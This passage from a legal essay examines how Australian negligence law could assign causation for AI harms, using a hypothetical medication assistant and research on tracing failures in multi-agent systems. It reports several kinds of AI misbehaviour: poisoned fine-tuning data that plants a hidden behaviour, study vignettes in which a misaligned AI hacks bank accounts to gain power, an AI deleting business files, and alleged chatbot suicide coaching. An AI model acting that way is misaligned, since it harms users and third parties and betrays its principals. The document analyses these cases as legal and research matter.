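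Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Homeopathic Learning* that harmful fine-tuning data with little effect alone can create a hidden behaviour once someone adds clean, contrasting data. A supplier could therefore test its dataset in isolation, find nothing, and still be responsible for data that cause harm when someone else mixes them with other data.

### Tracing a failure among several agents

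Some AI systems divide a job among several agents, each of which uses a language model for part of the work and passes messages to the others. A medication assistant might have one agent look up the drug, another calculate the dose and a third write the answer. An investigator would want to know which agent went wrong and at which step.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first large test of methods for finding the agent and step that caused a failure. It was built from the failures of 127 multi-agent systems. The paper defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success, and chooses the earliest if there are several. The best method, in which a language model read the logs, identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time. The best score for identifying the exact step was 14.2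 per cent.

Labelling the failures was hard for people too. Three experts spent about 84 hours on 184 failures and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels.

The definition resembles the but-for test, except that after correcting the mistake, Zhang and colleagues also correct the later steps. Suppose one agent recalls the wrong dose from the supplier's data and a later agent copies the same dose from the clinic's table. Under their definition, the earlier mistake is decisive, because the later lookup is corrected along with it. The but-for test leaves the later mistake in place, so the patient is still injured. Choosing the earliest error is also only a convention for producing one answer. Australian law has no such rule, and in March the court held both wrongdoers responsible although one had acted well before the other.

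Scores have improved since 2025. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise decisive steps from a language model's internal activity as it reads the log. On Who&When, the program found the exact step in 45.4 per cent of failures from automatically designed systems and 33.3 per cent from a system designed by people. On a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, it reached 91.4 per cent after training on part of that benchmark. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro because methods already get nearly all of them right. But each failure in Who&When Pro comes from one error planted in the run. A method that finds a single planted error may do much worse when two organisations have each supplied the same wrong dose.

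High scores can also come from the way people label failures. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step, without reading the log, was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time in their tests. In most of the failures in their own collection, the agent gave up, and the convention was to label that point. When they replayed the runs, only 66 of 596 failures (11.1 per cent) had a step that demonstrably made success impossible. On those, naming the last step did little better than chance.

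In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use reruns instead of labels. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The researchers restore the system to the moment before that step, substitute the new action, and let the original agent finish the job five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo, and subtract its success rate, because an agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck. On 62 failures, the best of 13 leading models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, although the differences between models were too uncertain for a reliable ranking. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

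This is much better evidence than an opinion about a log. Still, Canale and Soulis point out that a repair can work at a step other than the one where the trouble began. A later agent might have caught the wrong dose, as an unusually suspicious nurse might have, but that does not show that either was careless. A court would still have to ask whether reasonable care required the action the expert added.

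### When the answer varies

The worked example has so far ignored chance. Suppose the assistant's answers vary at random and that, with the supplier's error in the data, it recommends the dangerous dose in 30 of 100 replays. With the error corrected and nothing else changed, it does so in 12 of 100, because it sometimes copies the dose from the clinic's outdated table. On the day of the injury, it recommended the dangerous dose. What is the chance that the supplier's error was necessary for that recommendation?

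This calculation assumes for now that the error never prevents a dangerous dose, so every draw that goes wrong without the error also goes wrong with it. Of the 30 bad draws, 12 would have gone wrong anyway and 18 went wrong only because of the error. The chance that a given bad draw went wrong only because of the error is therefore (30 − 12)/30, or 60 per cent. If the assistant had given the dangerous dose 20 times without the error, the chance would be (30 − 20)/30, or about 33 per cent.

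| Out of 100 draws | 12 bad answers without the error | 20 bad answers without the error |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dose with or without the error | 12 | 20 |
| Dangerous dose only with the error | 18 | 10 |
| Safe dose either way | 70 | 70 |
| Chance that the error was necessary | 18/30 = 60% | 10/30 = 33% |

If a court accepted this evidence, 60 per cent would satisfy the balance of probabilities but 33 per cent would not, because the error has to more than double the rate of dangerous answers to meet that standard. The High Court reasoned similarly from probabilities in Strong v Woolworths.

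The assumption may be false. The wrong data might occasionally confuse the assistant so much that it refuses to answer in a draw where it would otherwise have copied the clinic's table. Each such draw removes one of the 12 bad answers from the group that would have gone wrong anyway, which raises the chance that the error was necessary. So 60 per cent is the lowest figure consistent with those rates, and the true one could be as high as 100. The same is true of the 33 per cent. Without the assumption, the supplier could not use that figure to show that its error was probably unnecessary, nor could the patient use it to show that the error was probably necessary.

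The number of replays also matters. With only 100 of each kind, sampling error gives the 60 per cent estimate a range of roughly 26 to 78 per cent, which does not settle whether it is more likely than not that the error was necessary. With 1,000 of each and the same proportions, the range narrows to about 52 to 67 per cent. Replays are usually cheap enough to run in these numbers, but those without the error need a retrained model, and retraining is expensive. If the expert can afford to retrain only once, the 12 per cent may partly reflect how that particular training run happened to turn out.

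*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) similarly uses repeated draws to study systems of agents. It draws one step again from the same model and measures how the distribution of final outcomes changes. So far its tests have used only artificial cases with known answers.

A saved random number could sometimes establish whether an error was necessary for the harm, when a percentage would give only a probability. Suppose the software gives the dangerous dose when the number is below 0.30 with the error, and below 0.12 without it. If the logged number was 0.20, the software would not have given that dose without the error, so the error was necessary. This fits the rule in Barnett that only the defendant's conduct may change. But a real answer uses hundreds of random numbers, one for each fragment of text. Once the corrected model chooses a different fragment, the later numbers apply to different sentences,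 and it is no longer obvious that keeping the same numbers keeps luck the same.

### Who holds the evidence

Each test needs records and access that the patient is unlikely to have.

| Test | What the expert needs | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with a changed prompt, source or check | The full prompt, including the table; the settings and model version; ideally the random numbers; a way to run the model | The clinic has the prompt, if it kept it; the supplier or the developer controls the model |
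| Another model version | The version used on the day and a corrected one | The supplier and the developer |
| Retraining | The starting model, the training data and settings, and enough computers | The supplier for its data; the developer for the base model |
| Data attribution | The model's parameters, the training data and often saved stages of the training | The same companies |

Even the supplier may lack some of this if it fine-tuned the model through the developer's service. Nief and colleagues worked with openly available models partly because OpenAI does not disclose the details of its fine-tuning procedure. Developers also withdraw old models, as Hilbert notes has already happened to GPT-4. Once a company deletes a model, nobody can replay a conversation on it.

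Hilbert is realistic about what a claimant faces. To prove that one design choice caused one answer, a claimant needs at least the expertise and money to test the system from outside, and ideally access to the company's own systems. Without that access, the claimant may have to rely on a legal presumption in place of the missing evidence.

The defendants have good reasons to run only some of the tests. The supplier and the clinic can each correct their own mistake and show that the assistant still gives the dangerous dose. The test that would help the patient most corrects both mistakes together. It requires both the supplier's data and the clinic's prompt, so neither defendant can run it alone, and neither has much reason to offer it. The patient's lawyers would have to know to ask for it.

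## Whether common sense can pick out the causes of an AI harm

Suppose the patient's lawyers obtain every test they ask for, so the judge knows which corrections would have prevented the injury. The judge must still decide whether the developer's missing check (M), the supplier's wrong data (D) and the clinic's outdated table (C) each caused it. Mason would have had the judge use common sense, but he did not explain how it works. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré had tried to explain it in *Causation in the Law* (1959, revised 1985).

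### Abnormal conditions and deliberate acts

Every event has countless necessary conditions, yet people usually name only one or two as its cause. Hart and Honoré thought that people make this choice according to principles that can be stated. *Commonsense causation in the law* (Summers, 2018) sets out these principles and partly defends them.

Their central idea is that a cause interferes with what would normally happen. When a building burns down, people blame a short circuit, a dropped cigarette or lightning. They don't blame the oxygen in the air, although the fire needed it, because it is always there. But if a fire broke out in a laboratory that takes precautions to keep oxygen out, people might well call the presence of oxygen the cause.

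Hart and Honoré wrote that what counts as normal is often "an artefact of human habit, custom, or convention". This allowed them to treat omissions as causes. For example, a driver's failure to turn on the lights in the dark can cause an accident because drivers normally turn them on.

They also gave special weight to free and deliberate human acts. Someone who means to bring about a harm, and does so, is its cause even if the act was predictable. If that person knowingly exploits a danger that someone else created, the earlier wrong counts only as a background condition. So in their example, the poisoner causes the death, not the supplier of the arsenic.

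Summers applies these principles only to conditions that have already passed the but-for test, though he mentions surplus causes as an established exception. On his approach, common sense could apply to D and C only if they fell within that exception. But Hart and Honoré had also described the idea behind the NESS test, which treats both D and C as causes, so it is fair to ask how their principles apply to the medication assistant.

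### What is normal for a model or a dataset

The principle about deliberate acts picks out nobody here, and it is little help when everyone was merely careless. The supplier chose its data and the clinic chose its table, but neither meant to hurt anyone. The nurse gave the drug on purpose but did not know the dose was dangerous. The principle would pick out a saboteur who had planted the wrong dose to injure patients.

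That leaves abnormality, which works best for the clinic. If clinics usually replace a dose table when a new one comes out, people can see that an outdated table departs from familiar practice without knowing anything about AI. But Summers cites research that distinguishes what is usual across a population from what is usual for one person. If this clinic always ran a year behind, its table was normal for it, though abnormal for clinics in general.

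The supplier's data are harder to classify as normal or abnormal. A wrong dose would be highly abnormal in a printed medical handbook, but a few errors may be normal in a large collection of text for training a model. A missing dose check may be unremarkable in a general-purpose base model and very unusual in software that hospitals buy to calculate doses. The judge has to choose a comparison before asking what is abnormal, and the patient and the developer would propose different ones. Long custom settles what is normal in driving, but developers have had only a few years to form customs about models and datasets, and they keep changing what they do.

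If the judge instead takes "normal" to mean what people ought to do, all three mistakes are abnormal, because the example assumes that the developer, the supplier and the clinic each breached a duty of care. The criterion then adds nothing to the finding that they were careless.

Kelley (1978), in *Causation and Justice*, argued that Hart and Honoré used "normal" in different senses. They used it for what the laws of nature would lead us to expect when discussing physical objects, and for what people habitually do when discussing omissions. Kelley imagines someone who makes tea the same way every morning. Pouring the water clearly causes the tea, although it is normal for that person. If "normal" keeps its physical meaning, calling the pouring an interference means only that there would have been no tea without it, which is the but-for test.

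On Kelley's view, people who call one omission a cause and ignore another are really assigning moral responsibility. The company that rented out the servers did not check the dose either, and its check would have worked as well as the developer's. We single out the developer because we think checking was the developer's job. That seems right, so a judge who relies on abnormality here needs a view about whose job it was to check.

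### Whether common sense is a test

Edelman agrees with a Victorian judge, Justice Dixon, that the common-sense approach is not a legal test. It encourages a judge to start from the conclusion that feels right and work down from it. One of Edelman's examples is *Lyle v Soc* (2009), in which a careless driver injured a woman. She was prescribed medication and later died after accidentally taking far too much of it. The trial judge held the driver liable for her death. The Western Australian Court of Appeal disagreed as a matter of common sense and experience, although she would not have taken the overdose but for the accident. Edelman accepts the result but would have said that the driver caused the death and that the death fell outside the scope of the driver's liability.

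The High Court of Australia has also lost confidence in the phrase "common sense". In *Comcare v Martin* (2016), a radio producer broke down when she learned that she had not won a promotion and would have to return to a supervisor she accused of bullying. A statute denied compensation for a condition suffered "as a result of" reasonable administrative action. Two Federal Court judges had thought those words required a common-sense approach. All five High Court judges rejected that reading because courts should interpret a causal phrase by looking at the statute's text, context and purpose. They repeated earlier doubts that common sense could provide a "useful, still less universal, legal norm".

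Hart and Honoré's defenders can reply that common sense need not be vague, even though judges have been vague about it. Summers points to decades of experiments that support both of Hart and Honoré's principles. In an early experiment, participants read about a man who either took an unusual route home or left the office earlier than usual. Psychologists later proposed that people who imagine how an accident might not have happened tend to change its exceptional features rather than its routine ones.

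Another defence of common sense, which does not depend on psychology, is that a judge cannot adjourn a trial until philosophers agree about causation. Kiefel made this point in *Tabet v Gett* (2010), in a passage that Hearsay reproduces. She said that the purpose of proof in law, unlike in science or philosophy, is to apportion legal responsibility, so courts must "reduce to legal certainty" questions that have no other conclusive answer. The case of the supplier and the clinic raises this problem, because the but-for test and NESS lead to opposite answers and nobody is likely to settle the theory before the trial.

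This is probably the best argument for Mason's approach, but it shows only that courts need some way to decide. A court could meet that need by adopting NESS for harms with surplus causes, and the next supplier would then know which test would apply.

### Disagreement in March itself

The common-sense approach did not lead judges to agree in March v Stramare, the case that made it famous. Edelman observes that the majority of the South Australian Full Court and the five High Court judges took opposite views on whether parking the truck was a cause of the accident. Of the nine judges who heard the case at trial and on appeal, seven treated the parking as a cause, and one of the seven, McHugh, used the but-for test to reach that conclusion.

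A defender could fairly call this a biased sample. Edelman himself says that difficult causation cases reach the highest courts largely because people disagree about them, so the many collisions in which everyone agrees never appear in the law reports. Judges can also disagree under stricter tests. In Strong v Woolworths, the Court of Appeal and a majority of the High Court disagreed about whether the lack of inspections satisfied the but-for test.

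But the judges in Strong disagreed about how long a chip had probably been on the floor, which a security camera could have settled. It is hard to think of any evidence that could have shown the Full Court that its common-sense view of whether the parked truck caused the crash was mistaken. AI harms also lack the many easy cases that give people shared expectations about driving.

### "The cause" and "a cause"

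Edelman traces the common-sense approach partly to a mistake about language. Hart and Honoré were right that people would refuse to call oxygen *the* cause of a fire, but he thinks this is only because a fire has several causes. A precise speaker would name both the lit match held to the paper and the presence of oxygen. Kelley raises a similar doubt about deliberate acts. "John hit him and broke his jaw" is just as true if John hit him accidentally, so intention does not seem to be part of what causal words mean.

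Summers replies that the critics mostly rely on their own intuitions about English usage, as Hart and Honoré did. He prefers the experiments, in which people pick out abnormal events and voluntary acts as causes over other conditions that were equally necessary. He adds that judges have often claimed to follow the ordinary person's idea of causation, so evidence about that idea matters even if it is philosophically wrong.

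Summers seems to be right about how people talk. But Edelman's objection still has force in negligence, where a claimant only has to show that the wrong was a cause of the injury. The patient may have good claims against all three organisations, and a judge who looks for the organisation that stands out could dismiss a claim that should succeed.

### Values behind the phrase

McHugh objected that common sense hides value judgments. Hart and Honoré called it a "blinding error" to dismiss all causal reasoning beyond the but-for test as disguised policy. They accepted that policy plays some part in these decisions and, as Summers presents it, claimed only that ordinary causal principles play a part too.

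Lord Hoffmann, a British judge, showed how much the common-sense answer about what caused a loss can depend on the legal question. In his example, which Justice Gummow of the High Court of Australia adopted in Chappel v Hart, a decorator forgot to lock a client's empty house when he went to fetch wallpaper, and a thief got in. If the thief is on trial, everyone will say that the thief, not the open door, caused the loss. If the owner sues the decorator, the decorator's carelessness counts as the cause, because his duty included guarding against thieves. Hoffmann concluded that a court must identify the scope of the rule, which is a question of law, before it can give a common-sense answer.

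Suppose again that a saboteur planted the wrong dose in the supplier's data. The developer's missing check would hardly come up at the saboteur's criminal trial, but it might decide the patient's claim against the developer if such checks are meant to catch wrong doses from any source. A judge who said only that common sense supported the patient would leave out this reason, the purpose of the check.

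Mason has a partial answer to the charge of concealment, since he wrote that value judgments enter into causation and wanted courts to use them openly. The charge is fairer against later judges who repeated his formula without giving reasons, but Gummow did give reasons. In Chappel, the surgeon had not warned Mrs Hart that a throat operation could damage her voice. She had specifically asked about that risk, and it materialised. If a badly given anaesthetic had hurt her instead, Gummow would not have treated the missing warning as a cause, although it would still have passed the but-for test. His reasoning is persuasive, but it comes from the purpose of the surgeon's duty and draws little on ordinary speech. Justice Kirby, who sat in the same case, accepted a description of this branch of the law as "highly discretionary and unpredictable".

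### Judgments about an AI that steals

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies of how ordinary people in Britain and the United States judge causation when one of the parties is an AI system. The first study had 50 participants and the others had about 160 each. Participants read a short story in which a user and an AI system each played a part in hacking bank accounts. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and ability to foresee the loss, and estimated how likely the loss would have been without that party.

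The second study varied how much the AI decided. In the misuse version, the user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts. In the other two versions, the AI was misaligned, meaning it pursued something its user did not want. In one, the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack. In the other, the AI chose both the goal, which was to gain power, and the method. The table gives average ratings for the user and then the AI. The effect size in brackets is the average gap between the two ratings divided by how much that gap varied between participants. An effect size of 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

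| Rating (user / AI) | User chose goal and method | User chose goal, AI chose method | AI chose both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causality | 82.0 / 62.2 (0.52) | 50.9 / 79.5 (0.69) | 48.0 / 78.1 (0.58) |
| Blame | 86.7 / 47.4 (0.96) | 49.7 / 73.7 (0.48) | 49.4 / 73.2 (0.44) |
| Foreseeability | 81.0 / 51.9 (0.73) | 42.3 / 68.9 (0.66) | 41.3 / 69.3 (0.61) |
| Likelihood of loss without that party | No clear difference | 41.0 / 19.0 (0.61) | 48.3 / 29.1 (0.47) |

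The misuse results support Hart and Honoré against Edelman. Participants thought the user and the AI were about equally necessary for the loss, yet they rated the user 20 points higher as a cause. They evidently meant more by "cause" than a necessary condition, and they gave more causal weight to the party that had made the choice. But they did the same when the AI chose the method, and Hart and Honoré's principle covers only human acts. A court that followed the participants' judgments might treat the AI's choice as the main cause of a loss, although nobody can sue the AI.

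Other results depended on details that should not matter to causation. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human chose to hack, the AI's causality rating was about 27, compared with 51 for a human who had made the same request.

Another study added a developer that had either skipped its security tests or ignored the results. Participants rated the developer as a major cause in both versions. The user's ratings fell, while the AI's hardly changed.

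The last study described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the AI chose the method, the user's causality rating fell from 50.9 to 25.0, although the user had done the same thing. This should worry a court, because the clinic's expert could truthfully describe the medication assistant as one product, or as a base model, a layer of fine-tuning, a prompt and a missing filter. If judges react as these participants did, the longer description might make the clinic look less like a cause.

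All five studies used one story about a crime, so the effects may differ in size for a careless error in a clinic. Carro and Lagnado cite mixed results from earlier work on other subjects. For example, people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers but judged humans and AI systems about equally in healthcare.

### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. The researchers first taught them simple versions of the tests for carelessness, but-for causation and foreseeability. The jurors then divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself.

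Just over a third of the jurors (36.3 per cent) put some fault on the AI in at least one case. The share varied widely between cases:

| Case | Judgments that put some fault on the AI |
|---|---|
| An author's confidential manuscript leaks through an AI system | 39.6% |
| An AI system deletes business files | 37.1% |
| A cloned voice makes a fake kidnapping convincing | 15.6% |
| A user passes an AI weight-loss plan to a friend with kidney problems | 9.5% |

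The weight-loss case is closest to the medication assistant, and it is the case in which jurors blamed the AI least often. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that case and the kidnapping case so that the deployer did not contribute to the harm, whereas in the other two it did. The jurors who blamed the AI disagreed about what kind of thing it was. One gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for deleting files without asking and did not want to blame the company separately. Another gave the AI 35 per cent for the same deletion but said it could act only within limits the deployer had set.

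The researchers next told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors had given identical answers in the manuscript case, and each moved the AI's 15 per cent differently:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| One gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
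| One enlarged every other share in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| One moved fault from the deployer to the others | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" to describe the AI's share of blame ending up with the victim or the user. If the deployer should absorb the AI's whole share, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, or 73 per cent. The extra fault went to the user alone in 31 judgments, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. Many of those jurors may only have scaled up the remaining shares, as the second juror in the table did. Measured against proportional scaling, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27 per cent. The lower figure is better evidence that jurors changed their view of the people involved, although a victim's compensation can shrink either way.

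The jurors' rankings of fault were fairly consistent with their yes-or-no answers about whether each party contributed to the harm, had an obligation to prevent it and could have prevented it. For pairs of parties who had contributed unintentionally, those answers predicted which party would receive at least as much fault as the other 84 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent if the shares were shuffled at random. The jurors were much less consistent about amounts. Parties with identical answers received shares within ten points of each other only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent by chance.

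Knowing the financial consequences made little difference to the jurors' findings. In a final round, some jurors learned of a rule under which compensation or liability jumps at a certain percentage of fault. Only 10 of their 258 judgments crossed that percentage.

The jurors had learned the but-for test and were dividing fault, so this experiment did not purely test untrained ideas about causation. They also worked alone, whereas real jurors deliberate. But in both experiments, how much people blamed one party depended on which other parties were listed. This points to a weakness, because under the but-for test, whether the clinic's table was a cause does not depend on whether the patient also sues the developer.

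These intuitions are probably stable enough to help a court when somebody chose to do harm, or when one party plainly had a duty and the others did not, but they are not stable enough to rank three careless organisations. Neither experiment tested two parties who had each supplied the same error, but Carro and Lagnado cite a finding that people hold each person less responsible when several have each done enough to cause the outcome. If that holds for AI systems, ordinary people would hold the supplier and the clinic each partly responsible, which is more sensible than the but-for test's result that neither was a cause.

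### Whose common sense Mason meant

Some judges have described the layperson's opinion as the standard. In 1942 Lord Wright, whom Summers quotes, said that causation should be understood as "the man in the street" would understand it. Laypeople on juries once decided such questions themselves. In a 1954 appeal to the High Court of Australia, a Victorian court had set aside a jury's verdict, partly because the trial judge had not properly explained how closely negligence must be connected with a collision. In the Victorian court's view, the jurors should have understood that negligence counted only if, on "a broad common-sense view", the negligent person could reasonably be held responsible in law. The High Court thought the judge's directions sufficient and reversed the Victorian court's decision.

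Mason seems to have used "common sense" to mean the practical judgment of a court that knows the legal purpose of the causal question, as opposed to a scientific or philosophical theory. He probably didn't mean public opinion, because he included value judgments and policy, which nobody expects a passer-by to supply. In March, judges decided the question at every level. Even jurors, under the direction the High Court approved in Royall, were to bear in mind that they were attributing legal responsibility.

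On that reading, a judge cannot be proved wrong by a survey, but also cannot claim that the answer is simply what everyone thinks. Hart and Honoré themselves acknowledged that once we understand ordinary ideas of causation, we may no longer want them to govern legal judgments.

In the Northern Territory, where the common law of March still applies, a judge could therefore find that the supplier and the clinic both caused the patient's injury. Many people would probably agree, because it seems wrong for two organisations that each supplied the dangerous dose to avoid liability by blaming each other. That is a good reason to hold them liable, but it concerns responsibility rather than causation, and the judge should state it openly.

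## Whether policy can decide who should answer

Mason thought that value judgments and policy belonged in decisions about causation, but he left later judges to work out which ones. As Carver and Smith (2014) explain in *Medical Negligence, Causation and Liability for Non-Disclosure of Risk*, courts in New South Wales now make those judgments under scope of liability, once the claimant has proved factual causation. Wallace v Kam, where a surgeon did not warn of two risks, shows how the High Court decides scope of liability.

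### The risk Mr Wallace would have accepted

Mr Wallace suffered temporary nerve damage from lying face down on the operating table for a long time. He would have accepted that risk, but the court assumed that a warning about paralysis would have made him refuse the operation.

Justice Beazley, one of the three judges in the New South Wales Court of Appeal, thought the surgeon should be liable on that assumption. The High Court of Australia set out the argument for her view. The surgeon had a duty to warn about nerve damage but did not, and nerve damage occurred. Making him pay would reinforce the duty, which he could otherwise ignore without consequence, and compensate Mr Wallace for an injury that full warnings would have prevented.

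The High Court decided against Mr Wallace because a doctor's duty to warn exists so that patients can avoid physical injuries whose risk they are not willing to take. The law does not compensate patients for losing the chance to choose, or for exposure to a danger that never materialises. Mr Wallace was willing to risk nerve damage, so the court treated him like a patient who had been warned of that risk and gone ahead.

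Skene (2013), in *Duty to Warn and Causation*, notes that the decision may seem to undermine the duty to inform patients. She replies that, in any negligence case, even a very culpable defendant pays nothing unless the breach caused a loss. That answer seems incomplete, because Mr Wallace did have an injury, and on the court's assumption he would have avoided it if the surgeon had given both warnings. He lost because the warnings were not meant to protect him from an injury he was willing to risk.

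The High Court distinguished cases in which several factors raise the risk of the same injury. Lord Caplan, a Scottish judge, had imagined an operation that carries a 1 per cent risk of a serious complication for most people. One patient has four special factors that each add another 1 per cent, but the doctor mentions only the ordinary risk. The patient would accept a 1 per cent risk but not a 5 per cent risk. Lord Caplan thought the doctor should be liable even if the ordinary factor produced the complication, because the patient never agreed to a 5 per cent risk. The High Court approved his reasoning for cases of this kind.

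An overdose from an AI system is also a single injury with several possible sources. Suppose the clinic told the patient that the medication assistant occasionally makes random errors, but not that its dose table was out of date. If the patient would have refused to rely on the assistant had they known the higher total risk, the clinic could not escape liability by showing that a random error caused the overdose.

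### What each duty was for

Under this method, a court first asks what harm the duty existed to prevent, then whether the claimant's injury was harm of that kind. The High Court has said that defendants are normally liable only for harm whose risk they had a duty to take care to avoid.

The court illustrated this limit with a mountaineer whose doctor carelessly tells him that his knee is fit for a difficult climb. He goes, and an avalanche injures him. With proper advice he would have stayed at home, so the careless advice is a but-for cause of his injury. But the doctor's duty concerned the knee, and the avalanche was unrelated to the knee.

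A claimant can pass this test and still lose, as Mr Wallace did. The High Court explained that duty and liability can differ in extent because a duty sets standards of conduct in advance, liability assigns responsibility afterwards, and different policies may apply to each. A court follows precedent where earlier decisions cover that class of case. In a new kind of case, it must explain its answer "in terms of legal policy", and a claim over several organisations' mistakes in one AI system would probably be new.

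The developer's position is fairly simple, because a check against a safe maximum exists to stop dangerous doses, whatever their source, and the patient's overdose is the harm it should have prevented. Suppose the developer had also failed to tell the clinic that the model stored patients' names insecurely, and the clinic would have rejected the assistant had it known. That failure would be another but-for cause of the overdose, but it would resemble the doctor's advice about the knee, because disclosing a privacy fault is meant to protect privacy.

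The supplier had to take care over the doses in its fine-tuning data, and the clinic had to keep its table current, because a wrong dose can injure a patient. The overdose is therefore the kind of harm that all three organisations' duties were meant to prevent, so the method does not distinguish between them.

The supplier and the clinic have an earlier defence, however, because neither of their mistakes was necessary for the injury. The patient needs the exceptional-case provision to overcome that defence. President Allsop of the Court of Appeal said that policy belongs under that provision as well as under scope of liability, and the High Court quoted the passage with approval.

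At that stage, the patient has a good argument based on the purpose of the two duties. Either source can feed a wrong dose into the assistant, so a patient is safe only if both organisations take care. If each could avoid liability by pointing to the other's mistake, the patient would lose the protection of both duties because both organisations had broken them. This seems a better reason for liability than an appeal to common sense. It explains why the supplier should answer for the harm but the student who wrote one forgotten web page should not, since nobody relied on the student to get doses right.

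One part of *Wallace* is harder to apply to AI. The surgeon was not liable because Mr Wallace himself would have accepted the risk of the injury he suffered. A clinic might knowingly tolerate a small rate of wrong doses in exchange for faster work. That could defeat the clinic's own claim against the supplier, but it would be odd to attribute the choice to the patient, who never made it.

### When somebody else acts later

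The purpose of a duty also helps decide whether someone's later act relieves the first party of liability. It usually does not if the risk of that act is part of what made the first party's conduct careless, as with the drunk driver who hit the parked truck in March v Stramare. Otherwise the duty would disappear whenever the danger it was meant to prevent occurred. Lord Hoffmann's decorator, for example, could never be liable for a theft after leaving the door unlocked, because the thief's act would always relieve him.

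The earlier party must have had a duty to guard against the sort of later act that occurred, and its breach must have made a difference. It is not enough that the later act was foreseeable. A developer can foresee that some clinics will enter wrong doses, but it does not have a duty to correct every clinic's records.

Suppose the developer did build the dose check, but the clinic switched it off because it interrupted the nurses too often. The clinic's table is correct this time, so the wrong dose comes only from the supplier's data. The supplier's error and the clinic's decision are both necessary for the injury. The supplier would probably remain liable, because one reason to get doses right at the source is that a later check may fail or be switched off. It would have a stronger defence if it had told the clinic that nobody had verified the doses and that the assistant was unsafe without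 the check, since the clinic would then have knowingly taken responsibility for the danger.

In this version, the developer provided a check, but the patient could still allege that it was badly designed, with so many false alarms that a busy clinic was bound to turn it off. If reasonable care required a more usable check, the developer should have tried to prevent exactly that decision by the clinic.

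A developer can also release a model openly, publishing its parameters so that anyone can download, change and run it. Suppose another firm downloads the base model, fine-tunes it on bad dosing data and sells the result to the clinic. The modification would be foreseeable, because people often download such models to fine-tune them. But that would not make the developer responsible for every error in another firm's data. If the developer had carelessly left out a check that would have survived the fine-tuning, it would probably remain liable, because the purpose of such a check is to catch wrong doses that others introduce.

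The developer would usually not be liable, however, if it built a reasonable check and the firm deliberately trained the model to ignore it. To succeed against the developer, the patient would have to show that reasonable care required a check that was harder to remove, or required the developer not to publish the model. The patient would also need evidence that this precaution would probably have prevented the injury, which the men shot at Adeels Palace lacked.

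Warnings raise a different problem, because a good warning may mean that the party who gave it was not careless. Suppose the assistant displays the same line under every answer, saying that AI can make mistakes, and the nurse ignores it. The developer should expect people to stop reading a message that never changes, so the nurse's inattention would not normally relieve the developer of responsibility. If the assistant instead displayed a prominent alert that this dose was ten times the usual maximum, and the nurse dismissed it without reading it, a court might decide that the developer had not been careless.

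Sometimes the person who ignores the warning is the person who is hurt. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a broadly similar claim, in which a man alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Under March, a user's carelessness would normally reduce the compensation without ending the claim. But if the user had understood a specific risk and chosen to take it, the claim might fail altogether under the reasoning in Wallace. A general notice that the system can be wrong is weak evidence of such a choice.

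A later act is most likely to relieve the earlier party of responsibility when it is meant to cause harm. If the nurse knew the dose was lethal and gave it in order to kill, the supplier's duty to keep its dosing data accurate would have little connection with the death, because the nurse was not misled and accurate data would not have prevented the murder.

Even so, a deliberate wrong does not always excuse a careless one. Mondaq's *Hunt & Hunt Lawyers v Mitchell Morgan Nominees Pty Ltd* summarises a 2013 High Court decision in which fraudsters had obtained a loan, and the lender's lawyers had drafted the mortgage so badly that it gave no security. The majority held that the fraudsters and the lawyers had caused the same damage. The lawyers wanted that result because it let them reduce their share of the loss, so the case is not direct authority on intervening acts. But it fits the argument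 from purpose, because a mortgage protects a lender against losing its money, and the fraud did not make the lawyers' mistake irrelevant.

An AI developer might likewise have a duty to stop its system from helping people who say they intend to hurt someone. A deliberate attack would then be the harm the duty existed to prevent. Whether developers have such a duty is one of the main disputes in the American lawsuits against OpenAI.

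### The lawsuits against OpenAI

American courts often treat these questions as matters of proximate cause, and the Australian statutes do not apply to them, but the parties are arguing about many of the same things. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on a Minnesota law journal's website, says the negligence and wrongful-death claims will probably depend on causation and the facts of each case.

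Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT acted as a suicide coach and systematically isolated him from the people he loved, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. They also allege that ChatGPT was a defective product, less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. That claim is difficult because courts have usually treated software as a service rather than a product.

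OpenAI denied in a November 2025 court filing that ChatGPT had caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports two of OpenAI's points: Adam had told the chatbot that he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm for several years before he used it, and the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

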